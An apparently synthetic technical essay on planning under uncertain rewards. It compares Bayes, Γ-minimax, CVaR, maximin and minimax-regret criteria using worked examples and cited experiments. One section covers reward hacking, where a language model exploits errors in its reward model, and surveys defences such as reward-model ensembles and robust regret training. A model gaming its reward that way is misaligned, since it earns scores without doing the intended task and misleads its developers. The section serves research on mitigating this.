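After asking questions and making observations, a planner often has probabilities that it trusts only as rough estimates. A Bayes planner treats these probabilities as exact, and a minimax planner discards them. Most of the criteria in between take the worst case over a limited set of priors, so much of the theory of minimax policies still applies to them.

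### A worst case over several priors

Γ-minimax planning replaces the single prior with a set of priors, called Γ. Herbert Robbins (1951) and I. J. Good (1952) proposed the idea for statisticians who have some prior information but not enough to fix one prior. For return, the planner solves

max over π of min over p in Γ of Σ pᵢ J(π, rᵢ).

The solution is a Bayes policy if Γ contains one prior, and a maximin policy if Γ contains every prior, because the worst prior then puts all its probability on the candidate that is worst for the policy.

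A prior affects expected return only through its mean reward. Γ-minimax planning for return is therefore ordinary maximin planning in which the candidate rewards are the priors' mean rewards, and the same linear programs solve it.

Suppose the planner in the running example believes that the probability p of r1 is between 0.45 and 0.7. A's expected return is 10p, which is at least 4.5. B's is 8(1 − p), which falls to 2.4 at p = 0.7. C always returns 5. At p = 0.45, A and B both return less than C, so any lottery that includes either of them guarantees less than 5, and the planner should choose C.

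The least favourable prior in the set is the one whose best reply earns least. The best reply earns 5 at every p from 0.45 to 0.5 and 10p above that, so every prior from 0.45 to 0.5 is least favourable. The table shows the effect of widening the set around a prior of 0.6.

| Probability of r1 | Policy | Guaranteed expected return | Least favourable members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | A | 6 | 0.6 |
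| 0.55 to 0.65 | A | 5.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.45 to 0.7 | C | 5 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | C | 5 | 3/8 to 1/2 |

Partial information raises the guarantee only if Γ excludes every prior that is least favourable for the full problem. The interval from 0.55 to 0.65 does this, but the interval from 0.45 to 0.7 includes such a prior and so gives the planner no better guarantee than knowing nothing. The guarantee of 5.5 is also a weaker kind of guarantee than maximin provides, because it is an average over the prior and A still returns 0 if r2 is true.

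The best policy for regret depends on the benchmark. If the planner compares itself with someone who knows the true reward, the least favourable value of p between 0.45 and 0.7 is 0.5, and the best policy is again 20% A and 80% C, with an expected regret of 4. If it compares itself with someone who knows the right prior but not the true reward, A falls short by at most 0.5 (at p = 0.45) and C by at most 2 (at p = 0.7). The planner then leans towards A, because a lottery of 80% A and 20% C reduces the largest shortfall to 0.4.

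### Trading average return for a guarantee

Γ need not be an interval. A planner with a favourite prior p₀ might allow for a probability ε that it is completely wrong. Γ then contains every prior of the form (1 − ε)p₀ + εq, where q can be any prior, and the worst case over Γ is

(1 − ε) J(π, r̄(p₀)) + ε minᵢ J(π, rᵢ).

This is a weighted sum of the average and worst-case returns.

In the bandit with 21 arms, the Bayes choice under the uniform prior is arm 14 and the maximin choice is arm 10. Let ε be the probability the planner gives to its prior being completely wrong. As ε rises from 0, the planner moves to arm 13 at about 0.04, arm 12 at 0.11, arm 11 at 0.18 and arm 10 at 0.25. At ε = 0.25, it therefore chooses the same arm as a maximin planner, who has no prior.

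Choosing ε in advance is difficult, so Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, compute the solutions for all weights at once. Their planner has a nominal reward, which is its best guess, and a polytope of possible rewards for each state. It maximises

λ × nominal return + (1 − λ) × worst-case return

for every λ from 0 to 1. They prove that this finds every efficient trade-off, meaning every policy whose nominal return cannot be raised without lowering its worst-case return.

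Linear-programming duality turns the worst-case term into a maximisation, as it does for candidate sets described by inequalities. The weight λ then appears only in the objective, so the feasible set is the same for every λ. The algorithm starts with the best worst-case policy at λ = 0 and breaks ties by nominal return. It then calculates the λ at which a neighbouring corner becomes equally good, moves there and repeats this until λ = 1. The policy does not change between these switching points. The number of steps can be exponential in theory, but Xu and Mannor report that the method works well in practice.

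In the running example, let the nominal reward be the mean reward at a probability of 0.6. The algorithm starts at C, which has a nominal return of 5 and a worst-case return of 5, and switches to A at λ = 5/6. Lotteries between the two give the rest of the curve. If a is the probability of A, the nominal return is 5 + a and the worst-case return is 5 − 5a, so each unit gained in nominal return lowers the worst-case return by five units.

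Xu and Mannor tested the method on a machine whose running costs rise and become less certain as it ages. At each stage, the planner keeps the machine running or pays a known price to replace it. The best policy for the nominal costs had an expected cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. At the other end of the curve, the worst-case policy had an expected cost of 18.76 and a worst-case cost of 25.68. Reducing the worst-case cost by 12% therefore required a 12% higher nominal cost.

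They also drew the running costs 300 times at random from their intervals. Policies near the nominal end had the lowest average cost but did worse on measures that heavily penalised large costs. Each cost varies independently here, so the worst case always puts every cost at the top of its interval. Choosing λ is therefore equivalent to adding a fixed fraction of each interval's half-width to the nominal cost and solving an ordinary MDP.

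Uncertain transitions make the trade-off harder. Xu and Mannor give an example in which the agent can reach the same state by two routes, and the best action there depends on the route. On one route, the agent reaches the state only under the worst-case transitions, so its action there affects only worst-case performance. On the other, it also reaches the state under the nominal transitions, so its action affects both nominal and worst-case performance. The best policy therefore needs memory, and the problem may become intractable.

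### Averaging the worst fraction of cases

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction f of cases, with each candidate reward function weighted by the prior. When f = 1, it is the ordinary average.

Suppose r1 has probability 0.6 and f is 0.5. For option A, the worst half of cases is all of r2 (probability 0.4, return 0) and part of r1 (probability 0.1, return 10). The average return over these cases, which is A's CVaR, is (0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 10)/0.5 = 2. C's CVaR is 5.

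The same number is the solution of a worst-case problem:

min over q of Σ qᵢ J(π, rᵢ), subject to 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/f and Σ qᵢ = 1.

The adversary can multiply the probability of any candidate by at most 1/f. To lower the average as far as possible, it raises the worst candidate's probability to its limit, then the next worst's, and stops when the probabilities add up to 1. The resulting average equals the average over the worst fraction f. In the example, the limit for r2 is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for r1 and gives A an average of 2 again.

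Maximising CVaR is therefore Γ-minimax planning with a set of priors that grows as f shrinks. In the example, the planner chooses A if f is above 0.8 and C if it is below. When f is no larger than the smallest candidate probability, the adversary can put all the weight on any one candidate, so the criterion is the same as maximin. Like maximin, CVaR of return is sensitive to the zero point of each candidate.

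Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, find the best policy with a linear program:

maximise t − (1/f) Σ pᵢ zᵢ
subject to zᵢ ≥ t − ⟨μ, rᵢ⟩ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, where μ is an occupancy measure.

Here t is a cut-off and zᵢ is how far the return under candidate i falls below it. At the solution, t is roughly the value at risk, which is the return that separates the worst fraction f from the rest. The value at risk is itself NP-hard to maximise, and it does not reflect how bad the returns below it are.

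BROIL maximises λ times the expected return plus 1 − λ times the CVaR. This limits the adversary further, because it cannot change a share λ of the prior. The program handles problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) optimises the same objective by gradient steps for continuous control problems. The method scores each trajectory under every sampled reward and finds the cut-off. For the CVaR term, it then follows the gradient only for rewards under which the policy's return is at or below the cut-off, weighting each by pᵢ/f. The agent needs no more experience than in ordinary training because the method re-scores trajectories already collected.

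Instead of limiting how far the adversary can change the prior, the planner can charge it for each change. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, use

min over q of [ Σ qᵢ rᵢ + β KL(q ‖ p) ] = −β log Σ pᵢ exp(−rᵢ/β),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. A very large β gives the mean and a β near zero gives the minimum.

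This criterion moves gradually between the two when it is applied to a whole policy's returns. In the running example with a prior of 0.6, the best policy chooses A with probability 0.04β and C otherwise, until it always chooses A at β of about 25. Hahami and colleagues apply the formula to each option's reward separately, which ignores the benefit of hedging. With their method, the choice jumps from C to A at β of about 12.

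### Lava and ambiguous demonstrations

Early experiments combined these criteria with methods that infer a distribution over rewards. In the lava experiment from *Inverse Reward Design*, the designer writes a reward for a gridworld map with 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot must then reach a target on new maps that are 5% lava. The inference assigns about equal probability to reward functions that would have produced similar behaviour on the training map, so the sampled reward functions give lava different values. The robot plans against the worst of these samples.

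In another version, two sensors agree about every terrain during training, but lava looks like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that optimises the designer's reward literally may head for the lava. The cautious robot goes to a target that both sensors recognise, because it cannot tell which sensor the designer meant to rely on.

The cautious robots touched lava less often than the literal ones in both versions, and also when the robot saw only 50 numerical features of each square. The task was much harder for every method when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

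The robot can take the minimum over the sampled rewards in two ways. If wᵢ · φ is the reward that sample i gives to features φ, the robot can choose the trajectory with the highest value of

minᵢ Σₜ wᵢ · φ(sₜ) or Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ · φ(sₜ).

The expression on the left uses one sample for the whole trajectory, while the one on the right takes the worst sample separately at each step. Suppose one sample gives lava −10 and marsh +2, and another gives lava +2 and marsh −10. A route that crosses one square of each has a total reward of −8 under either sample, but −20 if the minimum is taken at each step. A detour with a total reward of −12 is therefore worse than this route under the left expression but better under the right one.

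The step-by-step minimum is too pessimistic in theory but needs far fewer samples, which probably explains its better results. Suppose there are ten unfamiliar terrains, and each sample has an independent 50% chance of rating each one badly. With 100 samples, at least one will almost certainly rate any given terrain badly, but the chance that at least one of the 100 rates all ten badly is only about 9%.

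The reference level, or offset, for the sampled rewards also affects what the robot does when it is unsure. Setting the starting state's reward to zero under every sample makes the robot more likely to stay where it is when the samples disagree strongly. Using the average features from training as the offset, which worked best, makes it more likely to repeat its training behaviour. The third offset was the logarithm of the sum of exp(return) over all trajectories. This is a smooth version of the best available return, so planning with it over whole trajectories resembles minimising the largest regret.

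Brown and colleagues compared average-case and worst-case planning more directly. In one problem, a machine has four stages of wear and the planner can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing has a low average cost but a small chance of a very high one, especially for an old machine. They sampled 2,000 reward functions and calculated each policy's CVaR from its worst 1%, which is only 20 samples. The Bayes policy never replaced parts. The policy that maximised CVaR alone always replaced them in the last stage and sometimes in the two stages before. Intermediate policies gave up a little expected return for a large improvement in the worst 1%.

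In the other problem, the agent saw one demonstration that crossed only white squares and had to infer the cost of red ones. Brown and colleagues again drew 2,000 samples and averaged the worst 5%. They compared BROIL with a maximin method that guards against the largest deviation from the demonstrator's features, and with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which does not account for risk. The maximin policy avoided red but matched the demonstration so closely that it sometimes took a long time to finish. The maximum-entropy policy sometimes moved away from the exit. BROIL had a higher expected return and a higher CVaR than either.

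This comparison favours BROIL by design. The evaluation used the same sampled rewards that BROIL had optimised against, and no policy can beat BROIL's best weighted sum on those samples. The other two methods did not use the samples. The results show that the older methods were far from efficient on this problem, but they do not show that CVaR would do better under the demonstrator's true reward.

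### Several reward models for one language model

More recent work applies these ideas to language models, which developers train to score well on a reward model. If the reward model has errors, the language model may learn to exploit them, which is known as reward hacking. A common defence is to train several reward models and treat them as the candidate set.

The most cautious rule gives each response the lowest score that any of the reward models assigns it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that this keeps a response from scoring too high as long as at least one model does not overestimate it. The rule does not correct the score of a response that one model underestimates. Other rules use the mean score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

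Hahami and colleagues derive all three from their formula. The variance rule is exact, with a multiple of 1/(2β), if the uncertainty about the score follows a normal distribution. Otherwise it can be more pessimistic than any worst case. Option A in the running example has a mean of 6 and a variance of 24 at a prior of 0.6, so with β = 1 the rule gives it a score of 6 − 12 = −6, although A never returns less than 0. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models, and with five the estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

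*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared rules for combining five reward models on school-level maths problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and each rule picked the answer with the highest combined score.

| Rule | Correct answers chosen, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
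| Mean with an uncertainty penalty | 13 |

A perfect selector would have found a correct answer to 44 problems. The minimum did no harm here, but its one-problem advantage over the mean could easily be due to chance. Averaged over all the models, using five instead of one improved the choices slightly and greatly reduced how much the chosen answer's score overstated its quality.

Shared errors may explain why the rule matters so little. In another of Afrin and Shihab's tests, combining four reward models reduced the error only as much as 1.5 independent models would have. They also prove that the models' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all of them share. If every model overrates long answers by two points, their scores are the same as if long answers really were two points better. Every candidate is then wrong in the same direction, and a worst case over the candidates gives no protection.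 *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that good ensembles reduce reward hacking, but it persists when the models share errors.

The planner can instead build the candidate set around a single reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares maximin return with minimax regret when an adversary can change the scores of the responses to a prompt by a total of at most δ. Suppose three responses score 3, 2 and 0, and δ is 2. To minimise return, the adversary subtracts 2 from the score of the response the planner picks most often. The maximin planner therefore picks the first two responses equally often, which guarantees an expected return of 1.5. The minimax-regret planner picks the first with probability 75% and the second with probability 25%. Its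 regret is at most 0.75, while the even split can have a regret of 1.5.

The regret planner makes more use of the response ranking than the maximin planner does. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks every response to a prompt correctly, the regret policy's true return is at least as high as the maximin policy's, even if the scores are wrong.

They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters against one reward model and evaluated it with a larger reward model not used in training. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of comparisons. The table gives the largest improvement over the initial model, averaged over five runs. PPO and GRPO are standard training algorithms that treat the reward model's scores as correct.

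| Training method | Peak improvement on the held-out reward model |
|---|---|
| Minimax regret, full version | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Minimax regret, simpler version | 1.17 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 |
| Maximin return | 0.79 |

Maximin return achieved about a third less improvement than PPO with no protection. Minimax regret did better than maximin return in both versions, but only the full version beat GRPO. That version spreads its correction over several sampled responses and increases δ as the model moves away from its starting point. The advantage over ordinary training thus depends on these refinements as well as on the criterion. Wang and colleagues tuned the method's settings with a stronger reward model, which a developer may not have. The method added negligible computation.

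Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use a larger candidate set. It contains every reward whose correlation with the proxy reward is ρ in the situations that a reference policy visits. After rescaling all rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, they show that a policy's worst-case return is

ρm − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − m²),

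where m is the policy's average proxy reward and χ² measures how far its occupancy measure is from the reference policy's. Suppose the reference policy chooses equally among four actions with proxy rewards 1, 1, −1 and −1, and ρ is 0.5. Always taking the first action has a worst-case return of −0.72, because the true reward might be bad for that action and good for the second. Splitting evenly between the first two guarantees 0.5.

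Liu and colleagues tested this method on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a tomato-watering gridworld and language-model training, with five runs of each. The method had better worst-case returns than an earlier one that penalises distance from the reference policy, and its true returns were competitive. In the language-model task, an ensemble of reward models improved the true return only slightly over the reference policy and had a lower worst-case return than the new method.

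These results have two weaknesses. The worst-case returns use the same correlation that was used in training, so the measure favours the method. Part of the improvement also came from estimating the policy's occupancy measure more accurately, which helped the earlier method too. Liu and colleagues found the best correlation by training with several values, and it ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. They tried to reduce excessive caution by assuming the reward is a weighted sum of known features, but that version lost much of its advantage when the true reward included features missing in training.

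Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured how the strength of caution affects accuracy. They subtracted a penalty for unusual answers from the score given by a single reward model. They measured how unusual an answer was by the prediction error of a second network, which they had trained on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. A language model with three billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each maths problem, and the system chose the one with the best penalised score.

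| Weight on the penalty | Peak accuracy | Accuracy with 512 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 1 (penalty only) | 81.3% | 79.8% |

Without the penalty, generating more answers eventually made the chosen answer worse, because the system had more chances to find one that the reward model overrated. A strong penalty prevented most of this decline and also raised the peak quality of the chosen answer. The penalty requires training and running a second network, which takes about as much computation per answer as the reward model.

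The best weight depended on the task. On a set of harder and more varied reasoning problems, accuracy with 512 answers was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 22.1% with the penalty alone and 11.0% with both. The reward model was so unreliable there that ignoring it worked best. On the maths problems in the table it was still useful, and discarding it lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

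## Whether to plan for the worst case

A developer who can check a system's answers can tune its caution by experiment, as in the tests on maths problems, but a planner who never finds out the true reward has to choose a criterion by argument. According to the economist John Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), maximin was the prevailing opinion from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, but the Bayesian school then became dominant because maximin often recommended decisions that nobody could accept.

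### The Bayesian case

The best-known defence of averaging is in Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954). Savage starts from axioms about preferences. Under the central axiom, the sure-thing principle, a preference between two options should not depend on the states in which both give the same result. People who satisfy all the axioms choose as if they were maximising expected utility under some probability distribution.

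Maximin violates the sure-thing principle. In the earlier example, adding a third candidate that gave every option 0 removed the maximin planner's reason to prefer C to A, even though A and C do not differ under that candidate.

Savage also objected that maximin can make evidence worthless, which is the charge of ultrapessimism. Suppose someone must either use a ladder that may be defective or replace it. Replacing it returns −1 in either case, while using it returns −10 if it is defective and 1 if it is sound, so the maximin choice is to replace it. A free test is available, but it occasionally passes a defective ladder. Using the ladder whenever it passes would bring the expected return for a defective ladder below −1, so the maximin planner ignores the test, however rarely it makes that mistake.

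Savage thought the charge was valid against worst-case return but not against worst-case regret. Without a test, the minimax-regret planner uses the old ladder with probability 2/11, and the largest regret is 1.64. With a test that is right 90% of the time, the planner replaces the ladder if it fails the test and uses it with probability 74% if it passes. This reduces the largest regret to 0.67.

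Minimax regret may not avoid this flaw entirely. *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015) reports a 1992 argument by Parmigiani that it has the same problem. Information can lose its value under regret. If a test reveals only whether some harmless third candidate is true, the largest regret in the running example is still 4, so the planner would pay nothing for the test.

Harsanyi's main example is a choice between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Harsanyi gives no numbers, but suppose the New York job is worth 2, the Chicago job 10 and death in a crash −990. A planner who maximises expected value flies if the probability of a crash is below 0.8%. A maximin planner never flies, however small the probability, and by the same reasoning never crosses a street. Harsanyi calls this a failure of continuity, because behaviour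 depends wholly on an event the planner may consider almost impossible. Minimising the largest regret hardly helps, since a planner who does so chooses at random and flies with a probability of only 0.8%.

A defender of maximin can reply that the frequency of plane crashes is known. In an MDP, known chances go into the transition probabilities. Even a maximin planner averages over those and takes the worst case only over the reward. This answers the flight example, but the same problem arises when one of the candidate rewards is far-fetched.

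Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, propose softening worst-case planning by giving each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1 and weighting the outcomes in that state by it. The degrees need not add up to 1, so they are not probabilities. If the crash has a degree of one in a million, the regret planner flies with probability above 99.9%.

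Weighting does not fix maximin in the same way. Dominitz and Manski propose that raising a state's degree should never count against an option that is best in that state, and they find that weighted regret always has this property while weighted maximin often lacks it. In the running example, if r2 has a degree of ½, the regret planner moves from 20% A to 47% A, as one would expect when r2 matters less. The maximin planner treats the lower degree only as a halving of the returns under r2, so it guards against r2 more and moves from C to a lottery of 38% B and 62% C.

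Harsanyi concedes that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only when its expected utility is about as high as that of the Bayesian choice. On this view, maximin is at best a harmless approximation. But comparing expected utilities requires a probability distribution, which defenders of maximin say they lack.

### The case for maximin

Climate policy is an example of a problem without an obvious prior. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, notes that several dozen groups run climate models and that nobody has found an agreed way to rank them. Savage's axioms require the planner to act as if it had a prior, but do not specify which one. As Manski points out, the probabilities in Savage's theory are constructs that describe a consistent pattern of choices.

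Many people also reject the axioms in practice. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds the two colours in unknown proportions. *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) reports that people usually prefer to bet on the known urn, whichever colour they are betting on. No single prior explains this, because red and black cannot both have a probability below ½ in the unknown urn.

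In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms that permit such choices. They weakened the independence axiom of expected utility, which says that a preference between two options should not change when each is mixed in a lottery with the same third option. Suppose option E returns 1 under both r1 and r2. A maximin planner prefers E to A, because A might return 0. Now suppose a fair coin toss determines whether the planner gets the chosen option or B. Choosing A then guarantees an expected return of 4, and choosing E guarantees only 0.5, so the planner now prefers A. Gilboa and Schmeidler require independence only when the third option returns the same amount in every state, as C does.

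They also assume that a lottery between two equally good options is at least as good as either, which is true of A and B under maximin. In *Risk ambiguity and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent describe the axioms that followed Savage's as formal accounts of ambiguity aversion.

Someone who satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms maximises the lowest expected utility over some set of priors. This is the Γ-minimax criterion. Full maximin is the extreme case in which the set contains every prior. So the axioms make worst-case reasoning defensible, but they give a planner no reason to discard a rough prior that it has.

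*Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compares several criteria, including maximin itself, by their axioms. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that Milnor's axioms for maximin still single it out when different states allow different payoffs, provided that the ranges of payoffs overlap. They also find that when the payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, ignoring those bad states is consistent with the axioms too. For example, the ranges no longer overlap if we subtract 20 from every return under r2. A, B and C then return −20, −12 and −15 under r2, and at least 0 under r1, so maximin chooses B and takes no account of r1.

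Maximin planning also requires judgement, even without a prior, because someone has to choose the candidate set. Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that decision theory offers no guidance on this choice. The planner wrongly rejects some options as dominated if the set is too small, and keeps options it should reject if the set is too large.

### The case for regret

Those who favour regret judge a policy by how close it comes to the best one available. Manski (2019), in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, calls the minimax-regret choice "uniformly nearest to optimal". *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) describes maximin as deliberately conservative, whereas a treatment rule with a small maximum regret is nearly optimal in every state. It also accepts that Bayesian decisions may be compelling if the prior is credible.

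Savage defended minimax regret on practical grounds. If someone has a tip that another option is better, you can show that you will lose at most a certain amount with the minimax-regret option, and they cannot show the same for theirs. Savage found this persuasive if that amount is small, the alternative could lose far more in states you don't consider almost impossible, and your own probabilities are too vague to trust. Easily obtained observations often make the amount small.

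Savage also gave examples in which the rule does badly. One is an even-money bet, offered in the early 1950s, that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Someone following minimax regret would toss a coin to decide whether to accept, though almost anyone would have thought it a bad bet.

A second example is the earlier problem of estimating a coin's bias, now with 100,000 tosses. The ordinary estimate's largest expected squared error is only about 0.6% above the minimax estimate's, and the ordinary estimate is more accurate whenever the bias is more than 0.04 from ½. The minimax estimate could be the better choice only for someone at least 84% sure that the bias is between 0.4 and 0.6. In his 1971 preface to the second edition, Savage listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

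The criteria differ on several axioms. The first row of the table is what TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call bonus invariance. Under this axiom, adding the same bonus to every action's payoff in one state should not change your choice.

| Change that should not affect the choice | Bayes | Maximin return | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant to all returns under one candidate | Unaffected | Affected | Unaffected |
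| Listing a candidate twice | Unaffected if the copies share its probability | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Mixing every option with the same fixed option | Unaffected | Affected | Unaffected |
| Adding an option that the planner will not use | Unaffected | Unaffected | Affected |

Regret thus satisfies the independence axiom that maximin violates. If A and E are the only options, the regret planner chooses A with probability 90%, and it does the same when a coin may replace its choice with B, because this halves every regret. But regret violates the axiom in the last row, independence of irrelevant alternatives. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats this violation as the behavioural sign of ambiguity. This makes sense because a planner who is sure of the reward picks the option with the highest return, so unused options have no effect.

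### Is the minimax planner a Bayesian with an odd prior?

Every minimax policy is a best reply to a least favourable prior, so an observer who sees a single decision cannot rule out that the planner is a Bayesian who believes that prior. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish between a prior in this setting as the agent's belief about which candidate is true and as a distribution that nature selects.

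The two readings differ when the payoffs change. The table shows how adding the same amount to every return under r2 affects the least favourable prior for return.

| Change to r2 | Least favourable probability of r1 | Maximin policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/8 to 1/2 | C |
| Add 3 | 1/2 | 30% A, 70% C |
| Subtract 3 | 3/8 | 37.5% B, 62.5% C |

Adding 3 shrinks the range to a single point. But the agent would receive this bonus under r2 whatever it did, so the bonus is not evidence about whether r2 is true. A planner who gave r1 a probability of 0.4 would have no reason to move to 0.5. A belief of exactly 1/2 fits the first two rows, but no single belief fits the last two, so a Bayesian reading cannot explain all three.

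This inconsistency can leave the planner worse off under every candidate reward. Suppose it applies maximin separately to the problem with 3 added and the problem with 3 subtracted, and the true reward, r1 or r2, is the same in both. The first lottery has an expected return of 6.5 under either reward and the second has 3.125, for a total of 9.625. Choosing C in both problems would return 5 + 5 = 10 under r1 and 8 + 2 = 10 under r2. Applying maximin separately therefore lowers the planner's expected total by 0.375 whichever reward is true.

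These shifts don't affect the regret planner, but changes of scale do. Suppose it faces both the original problem and one in which r2 is multiplied by 10. Its two lotteries return a total of 7.4 under r1 and 75.4 under r2, whereas choosing A in the first problem and B in the second would return 10 and 80. A Bayes planner with one fixed prior that gives every candidate positive probability never loses in this way, because its separate choices also maximise the expected total.

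The minimax planner can reply by treating the two problems as one, which here leads to choosing C in both. This is a good reply when the planner knows which decisions are coming, and an MDP already joins many decisions into one policy. The reply is much weaker for a long series of unforeseen problems.

The Bayesian reading is wrong as a description, but the least favourable prior can still be used as the test Lim and Park suggest. In Harsanyi's example, the least favourable probability of a crash is at least 0.8% for return and exactly 0.8% for regret. Nobody who knows how rarely planes crash would believe either figure, so the planner should reject the policy.

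### Options that nobody uses

In the running example, the minimax-regret policy is 20% A and 80% C, with no use of B. Deleting B still changes the policy, because the best available return under r2 falls from 8 to 5. The new policy is 50% A and 50% C, with a largest regret of 2.5. The maximin planner chooses C in both cases.

Herman Chernoff raised this objection in the 1950s. Savage compares the behaviour to a shopper who would have bought chicken but takes duck on seeing that the butcher also has goose. He accepts that such a rule cannot be said to pick the best option, and defends it only as a rule of thumb for when the planner's probabilities are too vague to define "best".

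Savage finds the behaviour less strange in a committee whose members have the same values but different priors. Suppose the committee chooses the option that minimises the largest loss any member expects. A new option can change how much some members think they are giving up, and so change which of the old options the committee settles on as a compromise.

The effect has some justification, because a planner who chooses A under r2 gives up 8 when B is available and only 5 when it is not. But the same mechanism also lets a useless option change the policy. If the planner starts with only A and C, adding an option that returns −100 under r1 and 10 under r2 lowers the probability of A from 50% to zero, even though the planner never chooses the new option. Whoever draws up the list of options therefore has some control over the policy.

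Minimizing the largest regret can also produce cycles. Suppose three options return (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3) under three candidates, and lotteries are not allowed. In a choice between the first two, the largest regret is 1 for the first and 2 for the second, so the planner picks the first. By the same calculation, it picks the second over the third, and the third over the first.

Manski rejects the standard behind these objections. He argues that an agent wants to choose well from the options it has, and need not care whether its choice would fit with choices from hypothetical lists. On this view, any rule that respects dominance is rational, and even transitivity has a clear justification only when dominance orders the options. This answers Chernoff if the planner will make one decision, but not if it will face the three pairs in turn, because it might then pay a small fee for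 each swap and end up where it began.

### Does a lottery protect the planner?

A planner who uses a lottery to choose among options still ends up with only one of them. If the regret planner's lottery selects A, the regret may be 8, which is worse than the 5 the planner risked with C. Whether the lottery was worth using depends on when the adversary moves.

| Policy | Adversary moves before the draw | Adversary moves after the draw |
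|---|---|---|
| Largest regret: C | 5 | 5 |
| Largest regret: 20% A, 80% C | 4 | 5.6 |
| Lowest return with 3 added to r2: C | 5 | 5 |
| Lowest return with 3 added to r2: 30% A, 70% C | 6.5 | 4.4 |

An adversary who moves after the draw picks r2 against A and r1 against C. The regret lottery then has an average regret of 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.6, and the return lottery has an average return of 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.4. Choosing C outright is better in both problems.

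The first column applies if the reward was fixed before the agent acted. The second applies if a judge decides what to reward after seeing what the agent did, in which case randomising gives no protection.

Even in the first column, the lottery works only if the planner commits to its outcome. A planner who sees the outcome and applies the criterion again will want another draw, and the same will happen after every draw.

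Dividing a population avoids the difficulty. Manski considers a planner who assigns treatments to many people. Suppose the average benefit of treatment A is between 2 and 10, and that of B is between 3 and 8. Maximin gives everyone B, which has the higher lower bound. Minimax regret gives B to a fraction

(8 − 2) / [(8 − 2) + (10 − 3)] = 6/13

of the people, or about 46%, and A to the rest. The largest regret is 3.2 per person, compared with 6 if everyone gets A and 7 if everyone gets B. No draw decides the total, so this guarantee holds even against an adversary who sees the whole allocation. Some individuals still get the worse treatment, but the planner knows in advance how many are exposed to each mistake.

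### Conditions that favour each criterion

A prior can be useful without being exact. In the running example, the Bayes policy changes only where the probability of r1 crosses 3/8 or 1/2, so a planner who is sure the probability exceeds 1/2 can choose A without refining the estimate. If the planner's estimate is 0.6 but 0.2 is also plausible, the case for A is weak, because A returns 2 on average at 0.2 and B returns 6.4.

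The planner can also trust its prior on only some questions. Savage describes a maker of paper napkins who must decide how much to spend on quality control without knowing how the public will react to different levels of quality. He advises using minimax methods only for the state of the product and personal probabilities for the public's reaction, because applying minimax to both would drive the firm out of business.

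The choice narrows further depending on how comparable the rewards are, since maximin needs them to share both a zero point and units, while regret needs only shared units. If even the units are arbitrary, none of the three criteria has a firm basis, and the planner would do better to learn more about the rewards than to debate which criterion to use.

The choice of criterion matters less when the agent can learn and can undo its mistakes. In the repeated version of the running example, where the agent sees its rewards, a Bayes planner with a prior of 0.6 loses at most 8 of a possible 80, not much worse than the minimax-regret planner's 4.44.

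If choosing A or B is permanent, the Bayes planner still chooses A, but it loses all 80 under r2. The smallest achievable maximum regret rises from 4.44 to 40, and C, which guarantees 50, becomes much more attractive to anyone who doubts the prior. The case for maximin is strongest when a loss is permanent, a certain level of return is essential and the planner has no credible probabilities. If the planner can instead gather evidence at little loss before committing, regret is usually the better worst-case criterion, because maximin may give the planner no reason to look at the evidence.
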